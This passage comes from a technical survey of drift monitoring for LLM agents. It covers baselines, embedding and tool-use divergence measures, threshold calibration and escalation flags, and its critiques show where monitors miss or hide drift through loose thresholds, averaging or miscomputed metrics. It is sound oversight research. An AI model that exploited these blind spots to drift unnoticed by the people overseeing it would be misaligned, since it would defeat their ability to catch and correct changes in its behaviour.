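A frozen baseline treats every lasting change as drift, but much of an agent's work changes for good reasons. Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026), in *CONVODRIFT*, built a dataset of 15,727 conversations in which a user asks for a piece of writing and then for five revisions, such as a more formal or more casual tone. They label the first turn as free of drift by definition, and a later turn as drift when the user has requested a change of style. An assistant that follows these requests will move away from its first output. If the user wants the casual tone from then on, a frozen baseline could flag every remaining round, and reviewers would soon stop reading the flags.

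Letting the baseline roll forward would stop those flags, but it would also stop the flags for slow drift. A better compromise is to start a new baseline only after a person has reviewed and accepted the change. The operator also keeps the original baseline and occasionally compares the agent with it to see how far it has moved, because ten small approved changes, each reasonable by itself, may add up to an agent that nobody would have approved at the start.

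### When to start again

Some changes make the old baseline unusable whatever the reviewer thinks of the agent.

A new model version is the clearest case for replacing the baseline. When the version changes, Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj suspend the agent, discard its baseline and recent outputs, and readmit it only after it has passed its tests again and has a new baseline and threshold. But the operator may not know that the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that two of the providers contacted about suspected changes declined to give details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a system that checks for changes by regularly sending the same set of prompts to the model service and testing whether the distribution of answers has shifted.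 Because the prompts never change, a new assignment for the agent cannot cause a false alarm.

A new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) also calls for a new baseline. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend storing a hash of the approved prompt, a short code that changes if the text does, and comparing it with the hash of the prompt in use at every call. A new toolset also calls for a new baseline, because the agent's early outputs cannot show how it uses tools it did not yet have.

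A new embedding model is easier to deal with because the agent itself is unchanged. Two embedding models generally place the same text at different points, so old and new vectors are not comparable. If the operator kept the original texts, the new model can embed them again without collecting new outputs. When a monitor uses an LLM as a judge, an update to the judge can also look like drift in the agent. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of items with human scores. If the judge's scores for those items move, the judge has changed.

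Collecting new baselines can hide drift that is already under way. Suppose the company gives all 40 agents a new system prompt at round 30 and collects new baselines from rounds 30 to 39. Agent A changed at round 30, so its new baseline contains only the changed behaviour, and the monitor never flags it. Agent B drifts steadily. Its score starts at 1.0, the typical score of an unchanged agent, and rises by 0.04 each round, so it takes 25 rounds to reach the threshold of 2.0. Those rounds are now counted from the middle of the new baseline, so agent B passes the threshold in round 60, the last in the log, instead of just after round 40. Before discarding the old baselines, the company could compare each one with its replacement. The new prompt will probably have changed every agent's behaviour somewhat, but agent A should stand out if it changed much more than the others.

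## Measuring the distance between later and early outputs

Once the baseline is in place, the monitor measures how far later outputs are from it. It usually compares text by the distance between embeddings, and it can compare actions by how often the agent uses each tool. Both measures are normally above zero even for an unchanged agent, and a new topic or a small sample can raise them as much as real drift does.

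### Cosine distance

It helps to picture an embedding as an arrow, with the list of numbers giving the position of its tip. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v depends only on the angle between the arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus this similarity, so it runs from 0 to 2.

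Luo and Laban use it in the simplest possible way in SPASM. If A₀ is the agent's answer to a question before the conversation, Aₜ its answer to the same question at turn t, and E the embedding model, then

driftₜ = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

A monitor with a longer baseline can replace E(A₀) with the average of the baseline embeddings. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the difference. Suppose an agent's three baseline outputs have embeddings (0.8, 0.6), (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.6), and a later output has embedding (0.6, 0.8).

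| Later output compared with | Cosine similarity | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of the three, (0.87, 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If the monitor stores only the first output, the score could be 0.04 or 1.00, depending on which of the three the agent wrote first. The average is 0.40 regardless of the order.

Averaging also lowers the score of an agent that has not changed. The average in the example has a length r of 0.87, below 1 because the three outputs point in different directions. If the agent keeps producing these three outputs equally often, the mean distance from a new output to a randomly chosen earlier one is 1 − r² = 0.25, but the mean distance to the average is only 1 − r = 0.13. A threshold that suits the first kind of score would therefore be nearly twice as high as it should be for the second.

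The average can be misleading when an agent has two distinct jobs. Suppose half the baseline outputs are at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1). The average points halfway between them, so each normal output scores 0.29, while a new kind of output at (0.71, 0.71) scores zero. Using a separate baseline for each job avoids this problem.

### What a distance of 0.2 means

The meaning of a cosine distance depends on the embedding model that produced it. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compared several embedding models on the same sentence pairs, which people had rated for similarity. A cosine similarity of 0.8, or a distance of 0.2, corresponded to a human rating of 0.763 with one model and 0.189 with another. So the same drift score could mean a light paraphrase or a different subject, depending on the model.

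Some models place all texts in roughly the same direction, which shrinks the cosine distances between them. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at a cosine distance of 1. If a model added a third entry of 3 to both, as it might if every text shared a large common component, the distance would fall to 0.1, although the texts would differ exactly as they did before. It also matters whether a model was trained for comparison by cosine. Nine of the nineteen models in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), including BERT and GPT-2, were not.

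The models in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* ranked the sentence pairs in almost the same order. This helps a self-baseline, because the monitor only has to distinguish larger changes from smaller ones and can set its threshold using scores from the same model. A threshold copied from a paper, or kept after switching models, may be wrong. The paper proposes a calibration that converts each model's cosines to the scale of the human ratings. After calibration, a single threshold selected pairs with nearly the same precision for every model. On two datasets where people had rated the sentences under different instructions, the calibrated values no longer matched the ratings, but they were still comparable across models.

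Replacing embeddings with another way of representing text can even change which writer appears to have drifted further. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared how far human and LLM writing moved over time. The human writer moved further in roughly 68% to 80% of matched pairs when measured by meaning and emotional tone, but in only 22% to 26% when measured by weighted word counts. Switching to a second embedding model did not change the direction of the result. The agent that has drifted most in meaning may therefore not be the one that has drifted most in vocabulary.

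Even with a single embedding model, whether a distance is large depends on the agent's ordinary variation. Luo and Laban embedded whole simulated conversations in which one model played a client with an assigned persona. When GPT-4o-mini played both the client and the partner, conversations with the same persona were typically 0.09 apart. When DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced it as the partner, they were typically 0.34 apart. Different personas were about 0.50 apart in both cases. A distance of 0.2 would thus be unusual with the first partner but ordinary with the second.

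Luo and Laban tested a conversation history format that labels each message as the agent's own or its partner's. It lowered average drift by 0.031 for both GPT-4o-mini's answers about motivation and DeepSeek's answers about emotion. Relative to the variation between conversations, however, the improvement was about twice as large for GPT-4o-mini (0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for DeepSeek).

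A simple remedy is to divide each score by the same agent's average score when it has not changed, so that an ordinary output scores about 1.0. The scores for the four drifting agents in the example log are on this scale. A raw distance of 0.2 becomes 2.2 for an agent whose ordinary distance is 0.09, and 0.6 for one whose ordinary distance is 0.34.

### When the topic changes

Embeddings are built to capture what a text is about, so a new task can shift them more than a change in the agent's behaviour. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) computes the distance of each turn from the average embedding of the opening turns, which is almost exactly the drift score described above, and calls this drift from the opening topic. The score can rise either because the agent has changed or because the user has changed the subject.

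In an invented example, an embedding has three entries, which stand for billing, delivery and politeness. The agent's baseline is a polite reply about billing, at (2, 0, 1).

| Later reply | Embedding | Distance from baseline | Distance after subtracting the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, about delivery | (0, 2, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rude, about billing | (2, 0, −1) | 0.4 | 2 |

The harmless reply about delivery has twice the raw distance of the rude reply about billing, so any threshold that flags the rude reply also flags the harmless one.

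Asking **fixed questions** ensures that changes in the agent's answers don't come from changes in what it was asked. Luo and Laban used three questions: which values guided the agent's decisions "in this situation", how it usually coped with stress or uncertainty, and what currently motivated it in life.

They put the questions to a separate copy of the agent, as Ding and colleagues did in their coding sessions, so the answers did not enter the conversation. The method assumes that the right answers do not depend on the conversation's topic. That is doubtful for the first question, since "this situation" may change as the client explains a problem. The method also assumes that embeddings mostly ignore paraphrase, and how well they do so depends on the embedding model.

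**Matched inputs** suit logs that contain no fixed questions. The operator finds nearly identical early and late requests and compares only the replies to those. The match has to be close, even in details such as the order of a list. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots scored the same list of items every day in the weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Every model's scores differed much more from one day to the next than between repeats on the same day. A single day of news could hardly have changed opinions of actions taken months or years before, so the likelier cause was the order of the items, which changed only between days. A monitor that ignored this order would have reported a change in every chatbot on the first day. Over the next 24 days, drift in the scores for presidential actions grew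 by only 0.06 to 0.14 points for most models. Mistral's drift rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of one change to its system in the middle of the month.

**Subtracting what the topic explains** needs no extra questions or matching requests. In the table, the monitor subtracts the average embedding of billing replies, (2, 0, 0), from each billing reply, and the delivery average, (0, 2, 0), from each delivery reply, which leaves only politeness. Real embeddings have no single entry for a topic, so the operator must estimate each average from many replies, such as those from all 40 agents in the log. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) uses a more thorough version called linear concept erasure, which removes every direction in the embedding space that predicts a known nuisance, such as a document's source or language. Documents had clustered partly by source, but after the erasure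 the clusters mixed sources more evenly and still grouped documents by meaning.

Subtracting the average output for each topic requires a topic label for every output, and it can remove drift along with the unwanted variation between topics. If a billing agent starts discussing cryptocurrency with customers, the change of topic is the drift, and subtracting the average reply about cryptocurrency would make the agent look normal. Subtracting only the effect of the topic the user asked about is safer because it leaves in any topic the agent introduced, but it requires a log of the agent's inputs as well as its outputs.

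### Comparing how often an agent uses each tool

Tool calls are easier to compare than text because they fall into a small number of categories. The monitor counts how often the agent used each tool in the baseline and in a later period, and compares the two sets of shares. The standard measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is the early set of shares, q the later one, and m = ½(p + q) their average, then

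JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ)

where each sum runs over the tools. The divergence is zero for identical shares and reaches its maximum when the two periods have no tool in common. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit and the maximum is 1. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat and the maximum is 0.693. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it stays finite when the agent takes up a tool it never used before.

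Fernandez gives the shares for a simulated agent that chose among six tools and whose choices shifted gradually after step 50. Fernandez assigned each tool a risk rating in advance.

| Tool | Risk | First 50 steps | Last 50 steps | Contribution to the divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe read | 0.10 | 36% | 16% | 0.020 |
| Safe query | 0.10 | 36% | 10% | 0.039 |
| Moderate write | 0.50 | 14% | 32% | 0.018 |
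| Moderate send | 0.60 | 6% | 38% | 0.065 |
| Risky execute | 0.85 | 4% | 4% | 0.000 |
| Risky delegate | 0.90 | 4% | 0% | 0.014 |

The contributions add up to 0.156 nats, or 0.224 bits. The largest comes from the sending tool, whose share rose from 6% to 38%.

*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains the divergence as a guessing game. Someone tosses a coin to choose between the early and late shares, draws one tool call from the chosen set, and shows it to an observer. The divergence in bits is how much that call reduces the observer's uncertainty about the coin. The uncertainty starts at one bit, and in Fernandez's example one call removes a little under a quarter of it.

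The second way is to ask how many calls the observer needs. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, proved that N independent draws are enough to keep the chance of a wrong answer below ε if

N ≥ ln(1/ε) / JSD

with the divergence in nats. For an error of at most 5%, Fernandez's agent would need 20 calls, and an agent with a divergence of 0.025 nats would need 120. A monitor will generally need more, because Richter and colleagues assume that the observer knows both sets of shares exactly and has only to choose between them.

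The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the early and late shares, is easier to explain to a reviewer. Here it is 0.50, which means that half the early calls would have to go to a different tool to match the late pattern. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports both measures for models that answered the same four-option questions alone and then in a group, so the inputs were matched except for the added group.

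All these measures ignore the order of the calls. If an agent used to ask for approval before each payment and now asks afterwards, the share of its calls that goes to each tool stays the same.

### Could a rule have caught the shift?

The agent in Fernandez's simulation never broke a rule. Fernandez argues that this is no accident, and that rule checks are unable to reveal this kind of drift however carefully somebody designs them. The argument runs as follows:

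1. A rule check examines each action separately and reports only whether any action broke a rule.
2. Acceptable behaviour also depends on the history as a whole, such as the mix of tools.
3. Take a history with an unacceptable mix and replace any forbidden action with a permitted one, in such a way that the mix stays unacceptable. The check reports no violation.
4. Take an acceptable history that breaks no rule. The check again reports no violation.
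5. Since the reports are identical, nothing computed from them can distinguish the two histories.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises need attention. The formal theorem omits the second premise and requires only that some histories are acceptable and others are not. The theorem fails without that premise, because if "acceptable" meant "breaks no rule", the check would identify acceptable behaviour perfectly.

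The first premise is a claim about real systems, but Fernandez goes too far in asserting that every practical enforcement mechanism known to the author satisfies it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) surveys existing safeguards and finds that most act on single tool calls, but some match patterns across the whole record, such as one particular call followed by another. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) writes its rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, to catch harmful sequences of individually ordinary calls. Fernandez's own *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes a system whose decisions depend on an agent's accumulated history, including its rate of requests.

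A rule about the mix of calls would have caught the simulated agent. If a rule required at least half of the last 50 calls to be safe, the agent would have passed at the start, with 72%, and failed by the end, with 26%. Fernandez concedes something close to this, because the theorem does not apply to a check that can consult a record of the agent's original behaviour. This leaves the more modest claim that a rule check can reveal a shift in the mix only if somebody has written a rule about the mix. Somebody also has to choose the threshold for such a rule, which then applies to every agent, whereas a self-baseline takes its standard from each agent's own early calls.

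The simulation adds little support for the argument. Its rules forbade two tools and any delegation more than ten levels deep. Neither forbidden tool was among the six available to the agent, and in this scenario delegation stayed at one level. The agent could not have broken a rule, so the absence of violations results from the design.

### Why an unchanged agent scores above zero

Fernandez's monitor, the Invariant Measurement Layer, combines the divergence with two other quantities:

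score = 0.40 × divergence in tool use + 0.35 × average risk of the tools used + 0.25 × change in delegation depth

It then smooths the result, so that each new score is 15% of the latest value plus 85% of the previous score. After the first 50 steps, before any drift, the score was already 0.15, three quarters of the 0.20 threshold. It crossed the threshold at step 256, 206 steps after the drift began, and was 0.22 after 250 steps of drift.

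More than half of its score came from the average risk. The tools in the first 50 steps had an average risk of 0.248, which contributed 0.35 × 0.248 = 0.087. This part of the score does not compare the agent with its baseline. An agent whose ordinary job was to send messages with the "moderate send" tool would score 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 from this part alone, and would stay above the threshold even if its behaviour never changed. Average risk may be worth monitoring, but to measure drift the formula would have to subtract the baseline's average.

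Most of the remainder, 0.06, came from a reported divergence of 0.15. A set of calls has zero divergence from itself, so the first 50 steps and the baseline were presumably separate samples of the same behaviour. Two such samples almost never contain exactly the same shares, and the divergence counts every difference as positive, so chance differences cannot cancel out. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, worked out how large the effect is, for use in monitoring models of credit risk. If there are k categories and the two samples contain n and m independent observations from the same source, the divergence in nats approximately follows

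JSD ~ (1/8) (1/n + 1/m) χ²ₖ₋₁

The last term is a chi-square variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is k − 1. The average divergence with no change at all is therefore

(k − 1)(1/n + 1/m) / 8

| Tools | Calls in the baseline | Later calls | Average divergence with no change (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 50 | 50 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 50 | 10 | 0.075 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.125 |
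| 20 | 50 | 50 | 0.095 |

If each agent in the example log has six tools and calls one per round, the row with ten calls on each side applies. An unchanged agent would then average 0.125 nats when the monitor compares its ten baseline rounds with ten later ones. By comparison, Fernandez's large shift produced 0.156 nats with 50 calls on each side. A longer baseline would lower the unchanged agent's average, but with ten later calls it could not fall below 0.0625 nats, however long the baseline. Scores from windows of different lengths are therefore not comparable, and an agent will seem to drift in any period when it makes few calls.

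Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked the formula with 10,000 simulated pairs of samples in ten categories. The average divergence was 0.0023, which is what the formula gives for samples of 1,000. They report samples of 500 observations, for which the formula gives 0.0045, so the description or the code probably contains an error. The formula agrees with a direct calculation from the variances of the shares.

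However, it is an approximation for large samples. Each category should have at least five expected observations in each sample, and Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 observations in total per sample. Few agents will make that many calls in a baseline. In Fernandez's example, the two risky tools had only two calls each in the first 50 steps, so the values in the table are rough guides.

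Even so, chance cannot easily explain a divergence of 0.15 in that example. The expected value is 0.025 nats, and by the formula fewer than one unchanged sample in a thousand would reach 0.15, whether in nats or bits. More likely, the published figure is the square root of the divergence, which is what the *jensenshannon* function returns in SciPy, a widely used scientific library for Python. Squaring 0.15 gives 0.0225, about what two samples of the same behaviour should produce. The square root is a legitimate measure with some convenient mathematical properties, but it makes small values look much larger. If a monitor's threshold is set for one version and its code computes the other, it will either flag nearly every agent or miss nearly all drift.

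The published average risk for the last 50 steps is 0.3465, but the tool shares for those steps give 0.448. An average over all 300 steps would be close to the lower figure, so the monitor appears to have scored everything since step 0, mixing the drifted behaviour with the normal behaviour before it. This would explain some of the long delay. A window that covered only recent steps would have shown the change sooner, but with more noise.

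The simplest way to reduce the effect of small samples is to merge similar tools. If the monitor groups Fernandez's six tools into safe, moderate and risky, the divergence between the first and last 50 steps falls slightly, from 0.156 to 0.133 nats, but the average divergence when behaviour has not changed falls from 0.025 to 0.010. The shift therefore rises from about 6 times that average to 13 times. Merging would hide a shift within a group, for instance from reading records to querying them, so the operator should choose the groups before looking at the scores.

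Another option is to estimate the excess and subtract it. The bootstrap correction in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* draws new samples from the observed shares, measures how much resampling alone raises the divergence, and subtracts that amount. This corrects the average but leaves the random scatter around it. For small samples, Karasan and Hekimoğlu suggest permutation tests, which shuffle the observations between the two periods to find what divergence chance alone produces. Shuffling replaces the chi-square formula, and the same approach can set the threshold for a drift monitor.

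### Twelve measures in one index

An agent's wording and its tool use can change independently, which is a reason to combine many measures. Rath's Agent Stability Index combines twelve measures in four groups, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability.

| Group | Group weight | Measures | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of replies to equivalent inputs; similarity of written reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy | 0.100 |
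| Tool use | 0.25 | How often the agent uses each tool; order of calls; values passed to the tools | 0.083 |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages needed to hand over a task; how far agents keep to their own kinds of task | 0.083 |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in reply length; new kinds of error; share of interactions that need human correction | 0.067 |

The index is the weighted sum of the measures, and the weights make it hard to move. No single measure has a weight above 0.10, so if the others stay at 1, one or two measures can't bring the index below its threshold of 0.75, even if they fall to zero. Even three may not be enough. If all the measures of tool use fall to zero, the index is exactly 0.75, which is still not below the threshold. If all three measures of behavioural boundaries fall to zero, it is 0.80. An agent that needed human correction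 in every interaction, but was otherwise stable, would score 0.93.

The index is better suited to detecting a mild decline across all twelve measures. If they all slip to 0.74, the index drops below the threshold, although perhaps no single measure would attract attention alone. It is unclear whether this pattern is the more common one in real agents, and the studies of echoing and persona change suggest that it often isn't. For example, an agent that took its partner's side in a negotiation might keep the same tools, reply length and error rate.

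Rath does not specify how to convert the twelve measures to a common scale, so two teams could follow the description faithfully and get different indices from the same log. Some of the measures naturally fall between 0 and 1, but others do not. The measure of values passed to tools uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit, and the measure of tool choice uses a chi-square statistic, which grows with the number of calls.

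Rath also uses three cut-offs. An index below 0.85 counts as detectable drift, an index below 0.75 for three windows raises a flag, and an index below 0.70 defines the drifted systems in the comparison of outcomes. The most quoted result, that drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, uses the 0.85 cut-off, which is the easiest to cross. The index covers windows of 50 interactions and the baseline takes up the first 20, so the first window that contains only later behaviour ends at interaction 70. A quarter of the workflows fell below 0.85 by interaction 52, when any full window still included part of the baseline.

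In the reported results, systems with an index below 0.70 completed 50.6% of their tasks, against 87.3% for those above 0.85, and needed 0.98 human interventions per task instead of 0.31. Conflicts between agents rose from 0.08 to 0.47 per task. Some difference in interventions would appear even if drift had no consequences, because the intervention rate is one of the index's twelve components. The same is true of conflicts, which overlap with the index's measure of agreement. These components have small weights, so the overlap alone is unlikely to explain such large differences. The more serious limitation is that the rules of the simulation determined how drift and failure were related.

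The breakdown by group is also weakly supported. Over 500 interactions, behavioural boundaries, which Rath describes as the fastest group to decline, fell by 46%, while response consistency, which Rath describes as the most resilient, fell by 45%.

An operator can keep the twelve measures separate instead of adding them into an index. The monitor would compare each measure with its own ordinary variation and show the reviewer which ones moved. A complete change in the replies would then stand out, whereas in the index it lowers the agent's score by 0.10 to 0.90, still above all three cut-offs. However, each check would require twelve comparisons instead of one, and each comparison can raise a false alarm.

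## Setting a threshold from an unchanged agent's variation

To interpret a drift score, the operator needs an estimate of the null distribution, the spread of scores that an unchanged agent produces. If an unchanged agent scores above 1.5 in one check out of 20, a threshold of 1.5 has a false-alarm rate of 5% per check. A higher threshold has a lower rate, so the operator sets the threshold by deciding how many false alarms to accept.

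In the example log, the monitor makes 1,800 checks on agents that never drift. A false-alarm rate of 5% per check would produce about 90 false alarms, and a rate of 1% would produce about 18, but the higher threshold needed for 1% would miss more real drift. The chance that a flagged agent has changed depends on how common drift is as well as on the false-alarm rate.

### Five ways to set it

Suppose the ten baseline outputs of one agent in the example have drift scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.26. Each score is the output's distance from the average of the other nine. The average excludes the output being scored because an output that helped to form the average lies closer to it than a new one would.

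| Method | Threshold | False-alarm rate per check |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 2.0 | Unknown |
| Mean plus 2 standard deviations | 1.52 | 4.4% if scores follow a normal curve |
| Mean plus 3 standard deviations | 1.77 | 0.9% if scores follow a normal curve |
| 95th percentile of the ten scores | 1.42 | Between 9% and 18% |
| Highest of the ten scores | 1.60 | 9.1% |

Agent C's drift score levels off at 1.8, which is below the hand-picked threshold of 2.0 used so far but above all the others.

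**A threshold chosen by hand** is easy to explain and needs no data, but its false-alarm rate is unknown until someone runs the monitor on unchanged agents.

**A multiple of the standard deviation** is a less precise threshold than it looks. On a normal curve, 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean and 0.13% lie more than three above it. Those figures assume that the operator knows the true mean and standard deviation. If the operator estimates them from ten scores, the rates rise to 4.4% and 0.9%. Drift scores also tend to have a long upper tail. When the score measures divergence in tool use for an agent with six tools, the chi-square approximation puts 1.3% of an unchanged agent's scores more than three standard deviations above the mean, ten times the rate on a normal curve.

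**A quantile** requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution of scores, but it needs enough scores to show the upper tail. With ten scores, the 95th percentile lies between the two highest and depends only on them. Resampling can help when the drift score compares averages of many outputs, because the operator can build thousands of artificial averages from one baseline.

Ranking the new score against the baseline scores avoids estimating the curve. The monitor counts how many baseline scores are at least as high as the new one. If there are none, the new score is the highest so far, and the chance of that happening to an unchanged agent can be calculated from the number of baseline scores.

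**Tuning on labelled examples** means trying many thresholds on agents already labelled as drifted or unchanged, and keeping the one that best separates the two groups. Of the five methods, only this one also measures how much drift the threshold detects. But the threshold suits the kinds of drift in the examples, and the labels have to match what the operator wants to find. Kotalawala and colleagues, for instance, count requested changes of style as drift. Small sets of examples are also weak evidence of how well a threshold works. If none of 20 unchanged agents crosses a threshold, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms among 20 agents.

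### The limit for ten baseline rounds

Take n baseline scores and one new score from an agent that has not changed. If nothing distinguishes the new score from the others, each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The new one is therefore the highest with probability 1/(n + 1). More generally, if k baseline scores are at least as high as the new score, its p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

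The p-value is the chance that an unchanged agent would produce a score ranking at least this high. With ten baseline scores, it cannot fall below 1/11, or 9.1%, even if the agent starts writing in a different language. A test at the 5% level needs at least 19 baseline scores, and a test at the 1% level needs at least 99. The example log has only ten baseline rounds per agent, so this method cannot test a single new round at the 5% level.

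The shortage of data limits every method to some extent. Setting the threshold at a multiple of the standard deviation can give a lower false-alarm rate, but only if we assume a shape for the tail of the distribution, which ten scores are too few to show.

Waiting for more outputs helps. In the permutation test that Karasan and Hekimoğlu suggest, the smallest possible p-value is one over the number of ways to divide the outputs into early and late. With ten early outputs and one later output there are 11 divisions, which gives the same limit of 9.1%. With two later outputs there are 66, and the limit drops to 1.5%, but waiting for the second output adds one round of delay.

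### The matched bootstrap

With a baseline of hundreds of outputs, the operator can estimate the null distribution by resampling. A bootstrap uses the collected outputs to represent everything the agent might have produced. It draws new samples from them with replacement, so the same output can appear several times in one sample.

*Recursive Governance*, in which Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj set out their Golden Path baseline, uses a version that copies the comparison the monitor will make in operation. That comparison is the cosine distance between the average of the baseline embeddings and the average of the latest 100. For an agent in the highest risk tier, which has 500 baseline samples, the procedure is:

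1. Draw 500 embeddings from the baseline with replacement, average them, and scale the average to length 1.
2. Draw another 100 from the same baseline, independently, and treat them in the same way.
3. Record the cosine distance between the two averages. Both came from the same baseline, so the distance reflects only chance.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times.
5. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, set the threshold at the distance that only 5% of the repetitions exceed.

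The bootstrap is "matched" because the artificial samples have the same sizes as the real ones. Getting this wrong has surprisingly large effects.

### Why splitting the baseline in half fails

A more obvious procedure is to split the 500 baseline samples into two random halves, measure the distance between them, and repeat. Both halves come from an unchanged agent, but this procedure underestimates the ordinary variation in operation. The variance is proportional to 1/b + 1/n, where b and n are the two sample sizes. For two halves of 250, this is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. The monitor compares 500 samples with 100, which gives 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, or one and a half times as much.

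| Risk tier | Baseline samples | Later samples | Sum for two halves | Sum in operation | Threshold from halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 500 | 100 | 0.008 | 0.012 | Too low |
| Middle | 200 | 100 | 0.020 | 0.015 | Too high |
| Lowest | 50 | 100 | 0.080 | 0.030 | Too high |

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj attribute the low threshold to a later window smaller than the baseline, but the middle tier shows that this condition is not quite right. For a baseline of b samples and a later window of n, halving the baseline works only if 4/b = 1/b + 1/n, which means the window must be one third as long as the baseline. In the lowest tier, halving gave a threshold of 0.126, while the matched bootstrap gave about 0.052. As a result, one agent that had changed received a milder flag than it should have.

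In the highest tier, halving flagged roughly 90% of unchanged agents at a threshold meant to flag 5%. An error of one half in the variance would be too small to do this with a single measured quantity, but the simulated embeddings have 128 dimensions. The cosine distance between two averages is roughly half the sum of their squared differences in the 127 directions at right angles to the baseline. Each squared difference varies a great deal relative to its mean, but their sum does not, because high and low values largely cancel out.

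The distances between halves therefore cluster tightly, and 95% of them lie below about 1.2 times their average. In operation, an unchanged agent's average distance is 1.5 times the average between halves, so almost all of its distances exceed the threshold.

The next table shows this calculation, which uses the chi-square distribution and assumes that outputs vary equally in every direction. The last column shows how often an unchanged agent would exceed 1.5 times the correct 5% threshold.

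| Directions | Unchanged agents flagged after halving | Unchanged agents above 1.5 times the correct threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 67% | 0.003% |
| 127 | 94% | Under 0.0001% |

The 94% in the last row is close to the roughly 90% in the simulation. Real embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so a real monitor would probably behave like one of the middle rows, with a smaller but still serious error.

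### Two levels of flag

In this design, a score between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold raises a soft flag, and a person reads a random sample of the agent's recent reasoning while the agent continues to work. A score above 1.5 times the threshold raises a hard flag, which takes the agent offline and blocks every agent that depends on its output. A soft flag becomes a hard flag if nobody resolves it within 2, 5 or 14 days, depending on the tier.

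Setting a higher threshold for shutdown than for review is sensible because a needless review takes some of a reviewer's time, while a needless shutdown stops a working system and requires a complete revalidation. The multiplier of 1.5 is less satisfactory because the rate of false shutdowns then depends on how many directions the embeddings vary in, and can be 1.6% of checks or practically zero. It would be more consistent to give the hard flag its own false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%, and read its threshold from the same null distribution. That would take more than 1,000 repetitions, since only about one in 1,000 would exceed the threshold.

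Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the monitor on 17 simulated agents. The ten unchanged agents scored between about 0.6 and 0.9 times their thresholds. The seven changed agents all received hard flags, with scores between 3.3 and 8.3 times their thresholds.

None of the ten unchanged agents triggered a false alarm, but this is weak evidence about the false-alarm rate. The intended rates were 5%, 1% and 10% for the highest, middle and lowest tiers, which had three, three and four unchanged agents. A correctly calibrated monitor would raise no false alarms among these ten about 55% of the time, and one with twice the intended rates would raise none 28% of the time. Checking the calibration would require many more unchanged agents, or many repetitions with the same ones.

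The changed agents were also easy to detect. The simulation shifted their embeddings by adding a component of 0.60 at right angles to their usual direction. If that direction has length 1, the shift turns it by about 31 degrees, a cosine distance of 0.14, while the thresholds in the highest tier were only 0.020 to 0.022. By the approximation above, a component of about 0.09 would have given an agent in that tier an even chance of being flagged, so the method may be far more sensitive than the test required. It is unclear whether it would be as sensitive with real text, because the embeddings were random vectors, each independent of the one before.

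### When rounds are not interchangeable

The rank test and the permutation test both assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the outputs is equally likely. Independent outputs from an unchanged agent are exchangeable. The matched bootstrap makes a similar assumption, since it draws outputs one at a time and ignores their order.

A conversation can violate this assumption even when the agent has not changed, because each reply responds to earlier ones and the opening rounds may differ from the rest. If every agent's score rises gradually over an ordinary conversation, the latest score will usually be the highest, and the rank test will flag agents that are behaving normally.

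Similarity between neighbouring rounds causes trouble without any such trend. Suppose the correlation between consecutive outputs is ρ and falls by the same factor with each further step. The variance of an average over many rounds is then larger than it would be for independent outputs by a factor of

(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

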